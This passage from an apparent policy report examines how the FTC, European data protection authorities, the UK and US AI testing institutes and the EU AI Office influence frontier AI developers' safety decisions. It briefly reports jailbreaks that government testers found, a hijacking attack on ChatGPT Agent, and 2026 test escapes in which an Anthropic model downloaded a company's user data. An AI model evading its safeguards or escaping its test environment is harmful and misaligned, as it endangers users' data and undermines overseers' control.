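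The FTC has also changed since privacy officers learned to predict it. It normally had five commissioners, no more than three of them from the president's party, as the BBC explained in *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*. The president could remove them only for misconduct or neglect. Donald Trump fired both Democratic commissioners in March 2025. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, was told only that her service was "inconsistent with" the administration's priorities, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld her removal by six votes to three. The ruling struck down the commissioners' protection from removal and overturned a 1935 precedent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*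 (2026).

Ferguson also co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force, a White House body on AI. Trump has repeatedly called fears about AI a hoax, but has also said the government can use existing laws against AI companies that cause harm. The investigation became public one day after AI leaders signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. A president who can dismiss any commissioner can end the case, or press it harder against a company he no longer favours.

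Anthropic's stock market filing warned investors of "disproportionate regulatory action" over its position on AI safety, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*. The filing also warned that the FTC investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models, as Curi reported. Such filings list anything that might go wrong, and this one's risk section ran to about 94 pages, so the warnings are weak evidence that managers have changed a decision because of the FTC. They do illustrate the kind of uncertainty managers face. Privacy officers gained influence because they could predict the next settlement from previous ones. The FTC has no similar series of settlements on containing frontier models, and a developer that thinks the outcome depends on its standing with the White House will want a good lobbyist before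 it wants a stronger safety team.

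## European data protection authorities and Italy's action against ChatGPT

The FTC has protected privacy staff from dismissal only at companies it had already caught breaking the rules. In the European Union, by contrast, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer and gives that person some independence from management. It also allows national authorities to impose large fines or stop a company from using personal data. Italy's authority used the latter power against OpenAI in March 2023, and ChatGPT became unavailable in the country within two days.

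### A post that the law protects

Articles 37 to 39 of the GDPR set out who needs a data protection officer and what the officer does. Every public authority must have one, except courts acting in their judicial capacity. Any company must also have one if its core business involves large-scale, regular monitoring of people or large-scale handling of sensitive data such as health records. The officer can be an employee or an outside contractor.

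The company must involve its data protection officer in every issue that concerns personal data, early enough for the officer to influence the outcome, and must provide the resources the job needs. Nobody may tell the officer how to do the job, and the company may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management, advises the company, monitors whether it obeys the law, and acts as the data protection authority's contact there.

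A data protection officer cannot veto a risky use of personal data. The company must write an impact assessment and ask for the officer's advice before it starts, but it can ignore that advice. It has to consult the authority beforehand only if the assessment finds a high risk that the company cannot reduce. A safety team with the same rights could not stop a launch either, but managers would have to hear its objection, could not fire its head for making it, and would know that its head was in regular contact with the regulator.

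Courts and authorities have enforced these protections, though seldom with large fines. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice upheld a German rule that goes further than the GDPR by allowing companies to dismiss data protection officers only for serious cause. The following year it held that an officer may not also decide why and how the company uses personal data. In 2022 Berlin's authority fined a retail group's subsidiary €525,000 because its officer also managed two firms whose work he was supposed to check. The maximum fine for breaking the rules on officers is 2% of turnover, half the maximum for the most serious breaches.

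Twitter's privacy chief, who was also its data protection officer for Europe, resigned in November 2022. Ireland's data protection authority asked who had replaced him, and Twitter named an acting officer within days. The GDPR ensured that Twitter filled the post, but it could not make Elon Musk follow the officer's advice.

### Whether the officers gained influence

The post of data protection officer spread quickly. The International Association of Privacy Professionals estimated in 2019 that half a million organisations had registered one. Much less is known about what these officers can change.

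In 2023, 25 national authorities questioned organisations and their data protection officers about the officers' role and received more than 17,000 answers. The European Data Protection Board, where the authorities coordinate their work, published the results in January 2024. Most officers said that they had the necessary expertise and clearly defined tasks, and that nobody instructed them on how to do the job. The board also found that some officers had too few resources, conflicting duties or no regular access to top management. The answers probably lean favourable, since few officers would want to tell a regulator that their employer ignores them.

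In a survey of over 1,000 data protection professionals by the Vienna campaign group noyb, also published in January 2024, about 74% said that an authority inspecting an average company would find relevant violations. Roughly six in ten said that fines on other organisations influenced compliance at their own. The American privacy officers described FTC settlements as having the same effect. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because noyb wants tougher enforcement and its respondents chose to take part. It is still striking that so many compliance professionals thought the typical company was breaking the law.

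Neither survey compared companies that had an officer with similar companies that did not. Such a comparison is difficult because the law imposed the post on similar companies at the same time. Mulligan and Bamberger's findings in Germany, which had required such officers since the 1970s, are still the stronger evidence of influence. But those findings may not apply to the rest of Europe, where the GDPR introduced the post without Germany's works councils.

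### Fines in law and in practice

The most serious breaches of the GDPR carry a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. For the hypothetical company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum is $800 million. At a 5% chance of that fine, the expected cost is $40 million. That would justify delaying the new model by about a week, compared with five and a half days for the maximum fine under the AI Act.

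noyb calculated from official statistics that an average of only 1.3% of European data protection authorities' cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. Many of those cases were minor complaints, so a large company under investigation is more likely to be fined than the average suggests. Applying the average anyway would give an expected cost of $10.4 million, less than the cost of a two-day delay. Authorities also set fines well below the maximum. The largest so far, on Meta in 2023, was about 1% of the company's yearly revenue.

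| Company | Authority and year | Fine | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Ireland, 2023 | €1.2 billion | Sending European users' data to the United States |
| Meta | Italy, 2026 | €805 million | Access to photos and videos on users' phones |
| Amazon | Luxembourg, 2021 | €746 million (annulled) | Targeted advertising without proper consent |
| TikTok | Ireland, 2025 | €530 million | Sending European users' data to China |
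| Meta (Instagram) | Ireland, 2022 | €405 million | Publishing children's contact details |

The law firm DLA Piper put total GDPR fines at about €7.1 billion by January 2026. Ireland had imposed more than €4 billion of this but, according to Irish press reports, had collected only about €20 million, because companies do not pay until their court challenges are over, and some will never pay. In March 2026 a Luxembourg court annulled Amazon's fine. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law but found that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality. Milwaukee Sun's *Meta to appeal Italy’s €805 million fine over user photos* reported in November 2026 that Meta intends to appeal against the Italian fine. Meta also has 60 days to change the Facebook feature at issue.

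Large cases take years even before appeals begin. In August 2020, Ireland's regulator opened the inquiry that led to the €1.2 billion fine, and it reached a decision in May 2023. The underlying complaint about Facebook's data transfers dated from 2013. The TikTok inquiry took three years and eight months, long enough for a frontier developer to release several generations of models.

### The dispute over Ireland

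Ireland matters so much because of the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule. When a company's use of data affects people in several EU countries, the authority in the country where it has its main European establishment leads the case. For Google, Meta, TikTok, X and now OpenAI, that authority is Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated in 2021 that Ireland's Data Protection Commission had left 98% of the major cross-border cases referred to it unresolved. Helen Dixon, then the commissioner, rejected the criticism and argued that complex decisions had to be thorough enough to withstand a court challenge. Other authorities also thought Ireland was too lenient. In the WhatsApp case of 2021, the commission proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million, but a binding ruling by the European Data Protection Board led it to impose €225 million.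 In the Meta transfers case, Ireland proposed no fine, and the board required one.

Amazon's victory in Luxembourg gives Dixon's argument some support, but it doesn't explain why the Irish proposals were so much lower than what other regulators wanted. A lack of resources probably contributed to the delays. In 2024 the commission had about 250 staff and a budget of about €28 million, roughly Meta's profit every four hours. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed 70 people from authorities in all 27 member states and reported in 2024 that most authorities lacked the money and staff to do everything the law requires. From 2027, a new EU regulation will set deadlines of 12 to 15 months for most cross-border investigations.

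### Italy blocks ChatGPT

In March 2023 OpenAI had no establishment in the EU, so each national data protection authority could act against the company within its own country. On 20 March a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers, 440 of them in Italy.

Italy's authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, learned of the bug from the press. On 30 March its president used an emergency procedure to order OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy while the authority investigated. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, list its four grounds: OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data, had no proper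 legal basis for training its models on that data, produced false information about real people, and did nothing to check that users were at least 13.

OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy rather than keep the service running while it disputed the Garante's position. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023). OpenAI offered a meeting on 3 April, and on 5 April its top managers spoke to the authority's four commissioners by video.

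Six days later the commissioners set nine conditions, listed in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had until 30 April to meet the first seven, after which it could reopen the service:

- publish a notice explaining how it used people's data for training, including the data of people who had never used ChatGPT
- show users that notice before they registered
- rely on consent or "legitimate interest" as the legal basis for training on users' data, and no longer on its contract with them
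- let users object to training on their data
- let people who did not use ChatGPT object too
- correct false statements about people, or delete their data if correction was technically impossible
- ask users their age and keep out minors on the basis of the answer.

The other two were a plan for real age checks by 31 May and a publicity campaign in the Italian media by 15 May.

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, two days before the deadline (ANSA, *ChatGPT available in Italy again*, 2023). OpenAI had published the notice, added forms for objecting to training and requesting deletion, and added an age question for Italian users. It chose legitimate interest as its legal basis. It had not solved the problem of correction, and told the authority that it was still researching it. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* noted that OpenAI applied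 its changes across Europe, although the order covered only Italy.

OpenAI probably acted this quickly because it feared that other countries would follow Italy, rather than because of lost Italian sales. Authorities in Spain, France, Poland and several German states opened their own inquiries, and in April the European Data Protection Board set up a task force on ChatGPT. OpenAI's Italian sales were small. It later said that its €15 million fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*, which implies revenue of less than €1 million over four months.

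The lost revenue would also matter to a company with large European sales. If the EU brought in a fifth of the invented company's revenue, every day outside that market would cost it about $11 million. That figure isn't discounted by a 5% probability, because the order is already in force. Its managers would therefore have good reason to give the people who can satisfy the regulator whatever they ask for. At OpenAI those people were privacy lawyers and the engineers who built the forms and age checks. The Cross-Border Data Forum's assessment credited the European investigations with helping to push OpenAI to appoint a data protection officer, set up a European subsidiary and publish a privacy policy for the region.

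### The fine and its annulment

The Garante kept investigating after ChatGPT's return. It charged OpenAI in January 2024, decided on a fine of €15 million on 2 November and announced it on 20 December. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) put the fine at about 1.58% of OpenAI's 2023 turnover, which was just over $1 billion. The same share of the invented company's revenue would be $316 million. At a 5% chance of such a fine, the expected cost would be about $16 million, or roughly what the company would lose from three days' delay.

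Much of the decision concerned when OpenAI had documented its legal basis for training. The company said it began this work with outside lawyers on 11 January 2023, six weeks after launching ChatGPT, and finished a first draft on 24 February. It argued that it had released a research preview without expecting it to become popular, and that the GDPR applied only once Europeans started to use it as a service. The Garante replied that a company must comply before it uses personal data, and treated OpenAI's decision to wait until the product succeeded before complying as proof of negligence.

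The Garante split the fine into three parts. It set €9 million for the failures on legal basis, transparency and age checks, and €320,000 for not reporting the data breach to it. The remaining €5.68 million, more than a third of the total, was for disobeying its order to run a publicity campaign, and did not depend on how much harm ChatGPT had caused. OpenAI had placed an interview and advertisements in Italian newspapers without first agreeing the content with the Garante, which also considered the company's later proposals for television and radio inadequate.

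OpenAI appealed, and in March 2025 a judge suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's ordinary court, annulled the entire decision, but it ruled only on who had the right to decide the case.

OpenAI founded an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and on 15 February 2024 Ireland's regulator formally recognised it as the company's EU establishment. The Garante accepted that Ireland took over from that date, but only for continuing violations, and sent those parts of the file to Dublin. It claimed it could still punish violations that had ended earlier. The court disagreed and, relying on a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, held that any case still awaiting a final decision must move to the new lead authority. The Garante had pointed out that the opinion dealt "mainly" with continuing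 violations, but the court answered that "mainly" does not mean "only". Other authorities investigating the same conduct had already passed their files to Ireland.

Legal commentators disagree about the ruling. *Establish, Then Escape?*, an article on the European Law Blog, finds the court's reasoning on jurisdiction unpersuasive and warns of an enforcement gap for the period of ChatGPT's launch. The Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), considers the ruling consistent with earlier Italian case law and expects Ireland to take up the allegations. It also tells clients that the country they choose, and how quickly they are recognised there, is a "strategic lever for risk management". A company under investigation can therefore change its regulator by opening an office. The Garante can now appeal only to Italy's highest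 court, which strengthened the authority's powers in three rulings on procedural deadlines, as imgpress' *La Cassazione rafforza i poteri del Garante privacy* (2026) reported in September.

The fine was the only final GDPR decision in Europe on the launch of ChatGPT, and three years after the emergency order, OpenAI had paid nothing. The changes it made in April 2023 had lasted much better than the penalty. The emergency power behind them also partly survives the ruling, because the GDPR still allows any national authority to take urgent measures for up to three months against a company based in another member state.

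### Google, Meta, X and smaller developers

In other interventions, delays also achieved more than fines. In June 2023 Google postponed the EU launch of its chatbot, Bard, after Ireland's regulator said it had not received an impact assessment. Google launched it there a month later with extra privacy controls.

A year later the Irish regulator persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train models on European adults' public posts. Meta resumed almost a year after that, in May 2025, with clearer notices, easier ways to object and technical steps to remove identifying details, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. In August 2024 the regulator went to the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train Grok, xAI's chatbot, and X agreed to stop permanently. Neither case ended in a fine. Critics had called the regulator slow and lenient, but it got these results, probably partly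 because it acted before or soon after each company began using the posts, when the company wanted its permission to continue.

Italy has kept using emergency orders. It blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025 after the company said European law did not apply to it, and the ban was still in force in March 2026. Italy's fines on smaller developers have been modest. In July 2026 it imposed a €158,000 fine on the company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, partly for a late impact assessment and weak protection of minors (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, *AI*).

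### Dangerous capabilities fall outside the law

The Italian order is the clearest case since 2023 of a regulator removing a frontier developer's product from a market within days and obtaining changes within weeks. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most capable model, only 16 days before the order, but none of the nine conditions dealt with what the model could do, except where it made false statements about people or talked to children. The Garante had no authority to ask whether GPT-4 could help someone write malicious software or make a weapon.

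The GDPR's impact assessments cover risks to people's "rights and freedoms", which can include physical harm, but only when those risks arise from processing personal data. They generally don't cover a model's ability to break into computers. The test escapes of 2026 came closer to the law's scope, since one Anthropic model downloaded a company's user data. But the duty to report a breach within 72 hours falls on the organisation responsible for the data, which in that case was the company whose data was taken. A data protection officer at the developer could reasonably ask what had happened to the copied records, but would have no legal basis for advising against releasing a model on the grounds that it was too good at hacking.

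## AI safety institutes: testing companies without power over them

Government safety institutes test AI models for abilities that data protection law doesn't cover, such as breaking into computers or helping someone make a biological weapon. The two most important are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department. Neither can fine a company, demand access to a model or delay a release.

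The institutes can still be useful to a company's safety team. Government testers can draw on classified knowledge of how spies attack computers or what a weapons programme needs, which few companies have. A second opinion also helps the team persuade managers, who may dismiss its worry about a weak safeguard as excessive caution. That is harder to do once government testers have broken the safeguard and written down how.

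### From promises to institutes

In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they agreed to let independent experts test their models before release, share information about risks with governments, and protect their model weights, the files that let anyone who obtains them run the model. Nine more companies had signed by July 2024.

In November 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted a summit at Bletchley Park. Britain and the United States announced safety institutes that week, and leading developers agreed that governments could test their next models before release. In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below thresholds that the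 company itself would set.

Three months after Seoul, the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements left out other frontier developers and did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

Both institutes changed their names in 2025. In February the British one replaced "Safety" with "Security" and said it would concentrate on crime and national security, not on bias or free speech. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said in the U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement. The announcement also made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing. By October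 2026 CAISI had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

### Money, staff and leadership in late 2026

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The hypothetical company from the earlier calculations would earn more than CAISI's annual budget from its new model in two days. The British institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that it has attracted top technical talent despite paying less than the private sector, and that ten other countries have set up similar bodies.

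CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. The administration removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over in April, according to a letter to Lutnick from the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, has been acting director since then.

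The White House has taken a larger part in running CAISI. In the spring, Lutnick invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to co-manage it, and in October the administration planned to have three senior CAISI officials report to them, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Some critics told the Associated Press that this could politicise CAISI's findings or mute them to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the unit more prominence and money.

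### How a pre-release test works

The details vary between models, but a test usually goes like this:

1. The company tells the institute about a coming model, and they agree on what to test. By May 2026 CAISI had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.
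2. The company provides access, normally to a model that keeps running on its own computers. Developers often supply a version with reduced or no safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer reveals little about what it could do.
3. Testers set the model tasks. For OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, the American testers used 40 public hacking exercises, of which o1 solved 45%, compared with 35% for the best of the other models they tried. Other testers look for jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that a model ignores its safeguards.
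4. The institute reports to the company in private, and the company decides what to fix. NIST calls the results "voluntary product improvements".
5. The company decides whether and when to release the model.

The institutes have no guaranteed minimum time to test a model. In their first joint reports, on an Anthropic model and OpenAI's o1, they called their findings preliminary because they had limited time to test. They published the o1 report about two weeks after OpenAI released the model, too late to help customers decide at launch whether to wait before using it.

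American reports have since become rarer. In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible, arguing that open findings help other researchers. In July the two institutes still published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. Khanna also cited reports that CAISI had removed documents about its agreements with companies, which makes it harder for outsiders to check the terms.

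CAISI also develops new tests with outside partners. Under a research agreement, Scale AI wrote 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for legitimate or harmful purposes, and kept them private so that models could not be trained on them. Scale tested about 30 models, which usually answered even when they recognised that the answer might be misused, FedScoop reported. A safety team could use this result to show managers that a model's caution does not necessarily affect what it does.

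### Flaws that companies fixed

The best-documented success involves ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a web browser for its user. In July 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in it. An attacker who combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they were logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

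The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports that year on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Government testers found a jailbreak of Anthropic's safeguards that worked across many kinds of harmful request, and the company restructured the safeguards instead of blocking only that attack. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the British institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests.

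The companies published much of this evidence, and they had reason to choose flattering examples. Almost any manager would also have approved the repairs, since no company wants criminals to hijack its product and a day of engineers' time costs little. A finding that called for a month's delay would be a harder test of an institute's influence, but no developer appears to have publicly attributed such a delay to an institute's findings.

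### Promises that companies missed

Politico reported in April 2024, less than six months after the Bletchley agreement, that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had not yet let the British institute test a model before release. Only Google DeepMind had come close to doing so. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that such testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement.

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a safety report. It described the release as experimental, and published a short document on 16 April and a fuller one at the end of the month. In August, Time reported that 60 British politicians had accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and that the company had given the British institute access only after the release. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments. It faced no penalty and kept the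 model on sale.

xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025, promised a final version within three months and produced it in August. Of the 20 companies that had by then signed the Seoul commitments, METR counted 12 with a published framework.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scored all 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments against a detailed rubric, based on what they had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On the promise to protect model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. This score partly measures secrecy, since a company might protect its weights well without disclosing how. But a promise that outsiders can't check is also of little use to a safety team trying to hold managers to it.

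*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) examined the Seoul promises by scoring the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The criteria are stricter than anything the companies had signed, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. Most of these companies had kept their promise to publish a framework but left its contents loose.

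### Executive Order 14409

For a few weeks in the spring of 2026, it seemed possible that the US government would make testing compulsory. On 2 June, President Trump instead signed an executive order that asks developers to take part voluntarily. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), a developer can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order expressly rules out using this section to create a licence or permit for new models.

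The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects government networks, decides which models are covered, using a classified test of hacking ability. CAISI doesn't have a central role, and its parent body is only one of those that the agencies in charge must consult. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers' money, assess the standard.

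The Trump administration finalised its voluntary AI safety tests in August, but officials did not immediately explain what they would measure or how they would report results (Rozen, 2026, in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). More than a month later, the framework was still unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In September, Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under another voluntary pact. ABC News reported that, as of November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor that pact.

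Law firms nevertheless told clients to take the order seriously. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) described it as voluntary in form but backed by substantial new institutions. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggested that developers consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days.

If managers follow that suggestion, it could help a safety team more than any test result. The month's delay in the earlier example was expensive because it came after everyone had agreed on a launch date. If the month is already in the schedule, the safety team doesn't have to argue for it and can use the time for its own tests. But the 30 days are a maximum, and a company in a hurry can offer fewer or none.

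### The directive that took two models offline

Ten days after signing the order, the administration imposed mandatory export controls on two Anthropic models. The company had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Fable was widely available, but Anthropic restricted access to the more capable Mythos because of its hacking ability. On Friday the government directed Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic took both offline, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), which called the controls the government's most significant restriction so far on access to advanced AI.

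The Commerce Department blocked foreign access to Anthropic's newest models after officials reportedly found ways around their safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic called it a misunderstanding and said the directive had not specified the national security concern. It said governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

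The institutes cannot impose this kind of sanction, but the department that houses CAISI did. Managers at other developers have now seen a product withdrawn within days of a government finding that a safeguard was weak. Suppose the invented company's managers put the chance of a 30-day withdrawal at 5%. The expected cost would be about $8 million, enough to justify a delay of a day and a half. If the safety team showed that a particular flaw raised the chance to 50%, the expected cost would be $82 million, enough to justify a 15-day delay.

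Nobody outside the government could say with confidence what makes such a directive more or less likely. A directive without stated reasons may frighten managers, but the safety team can't learn from it, as it could from an FTC complaint, which repair would have been enough. The official's criticism of Anthropic's attitude may even suggest that good relations with Washington matter as much as good safeguards.

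The administration also pressured companies over decisions that the order had left to them. By July it was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

### Seventeen days without early British access

The British institute's dependence on goodwill became obvious that September. On the 22nd, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with the institute until American agencies had tested them. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to British testers.

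The White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The companies did not object, and Anthropic restricted the British institute's work on another model, Claude Mythos 5.1, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026).

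The administration reversed its request on 11 October, according to a Telegraph report carried by The Straits Times (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). By then the September models had been on public sale for almost three weeks. British testers could use them like any other customer, but had lost the chance to report flaws before launch.

The White House had only made a request, as the British institute does when it asks for a model. Companies probably complied because the White House controls export licences and government contracts, and had shown in June that it would act.

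Britain could change this by passing a law. In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, and that July the new government said again that it would seek to legislate. Ministers then postponed the bill several times. In October 2026, the government was preparing to call for tougher AI security and international regulation, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in November 2026 that the institute still had no power to compel access and only legislation could provide it. The European Union has already given its AI Office a legal right to request access to models.

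### What a safety team can point to

On a sceptical view, an institute's finding is an opinion that managers may overrule. A company faces no fine, however many flaws the institute finds. Google lost nothing by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro first and documenting it later. A company can also cite the test as evidence of responsibility, whatever it did with the results, which would be symbolic compliance even though no law applies.

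Supporters of the institutes cite their staff's expertise. Budd called CAISI's staff a trusted resource for leading developers, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the unit more money and support. OpenAI may have done so because it values the testing or because it prefers a friendly voluntary body to a regulator. The repairs to ChatGPT Agent are better evidence that developers value this expertise, because OpenAI's engineers acted on a specific flaw within a day without any threat of punishment.

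Test findings can also reach people who do have power over companies. NIST says evaluators from across government may take part in CAISI's tests, and the related taskforce includes more than ten agencies, according to the NIST page *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. A safety team can therefore warn managers that the Commerce Department or the NSA will probably learn of a weakness the team has found. But that prospect might also lead a company to give testers less access, such as only a version with its safeguards intact, and nobody could prevent this because the tests are voluntary.

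A safety team can also argue that a law may come, and that a company that builds good testing now will find it cheaper to comply later. Skadden called the American framework a possible foundation for more substantial oversight, and Congress has bills that would establish CAISI in law. But managers will remember earlier forecasts. If their safety team told them in 2024 to prepare for a British AI law, they have now waited more than two years without one.

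## The EU AI Office: powers, staff and first enforcement

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, and allows the European Commission to punish those that don't. The Commission created the AI Office in 2024 to supervise these developers. Unlike the GDPR, the Act applies directly to dangerous capabilities such as hacking. Britain keeps postponing a similar law.

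In its first four months with enforcement powers, the AI Office sent companies questions and assessed their answers. It had not fined any company by early December 2026, but the Commission was reportedly preparing its first formal cases, against OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Which models the Act covers

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can do many different tasks. Developers of these models must keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most advanced models.

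Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so 10,000 of them would reach the threshold in about 29 days. Epoch AI, a research group, had identified more than 30 models above the threshold by June 2025. All the frontier developers train such models.

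A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is not dangerous despite its size. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, and according to its guidance on AI agents, a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in that decision. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness, but frontier developers replace their models so quickly that this concession matters little to them.

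Article 55 gives the developer of a systemic-risk model four further duties:

- test the model by state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, sale or use
- document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay"
- protect the model and the computers it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

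The risks that the AI Act requires frontier developers to mitigate include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, hacking and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Act does not specify how much mitigation is enough, and similar regulatory ambiguity made American privacy officers useful.

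### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is a more detailed guide that independent experts drafted for the Commission. Signing is voluntary, and a company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act. The three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last concerns systemic risk.

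Under that chapter, a company must write a safety framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. It decides in advance how much risk it will accept, and must not release a model that exceeds that level. Before a release, it normally sends the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards. The company still writes its own framework, as it did under the voluntary promises made in Seoul, but a regulator now reads it and can ask the company to explain any departure from it.

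The Code also gives safety teams time and an outside opinion. Companies must normally bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. As a rough guide, the Code treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations. That is about the month the safety team in the earlier example asked for, so a team at a company that had signed the Code could present the same request as a normal part of compliance.

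The Code sets specific deadlines for the requirement to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A company has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved.

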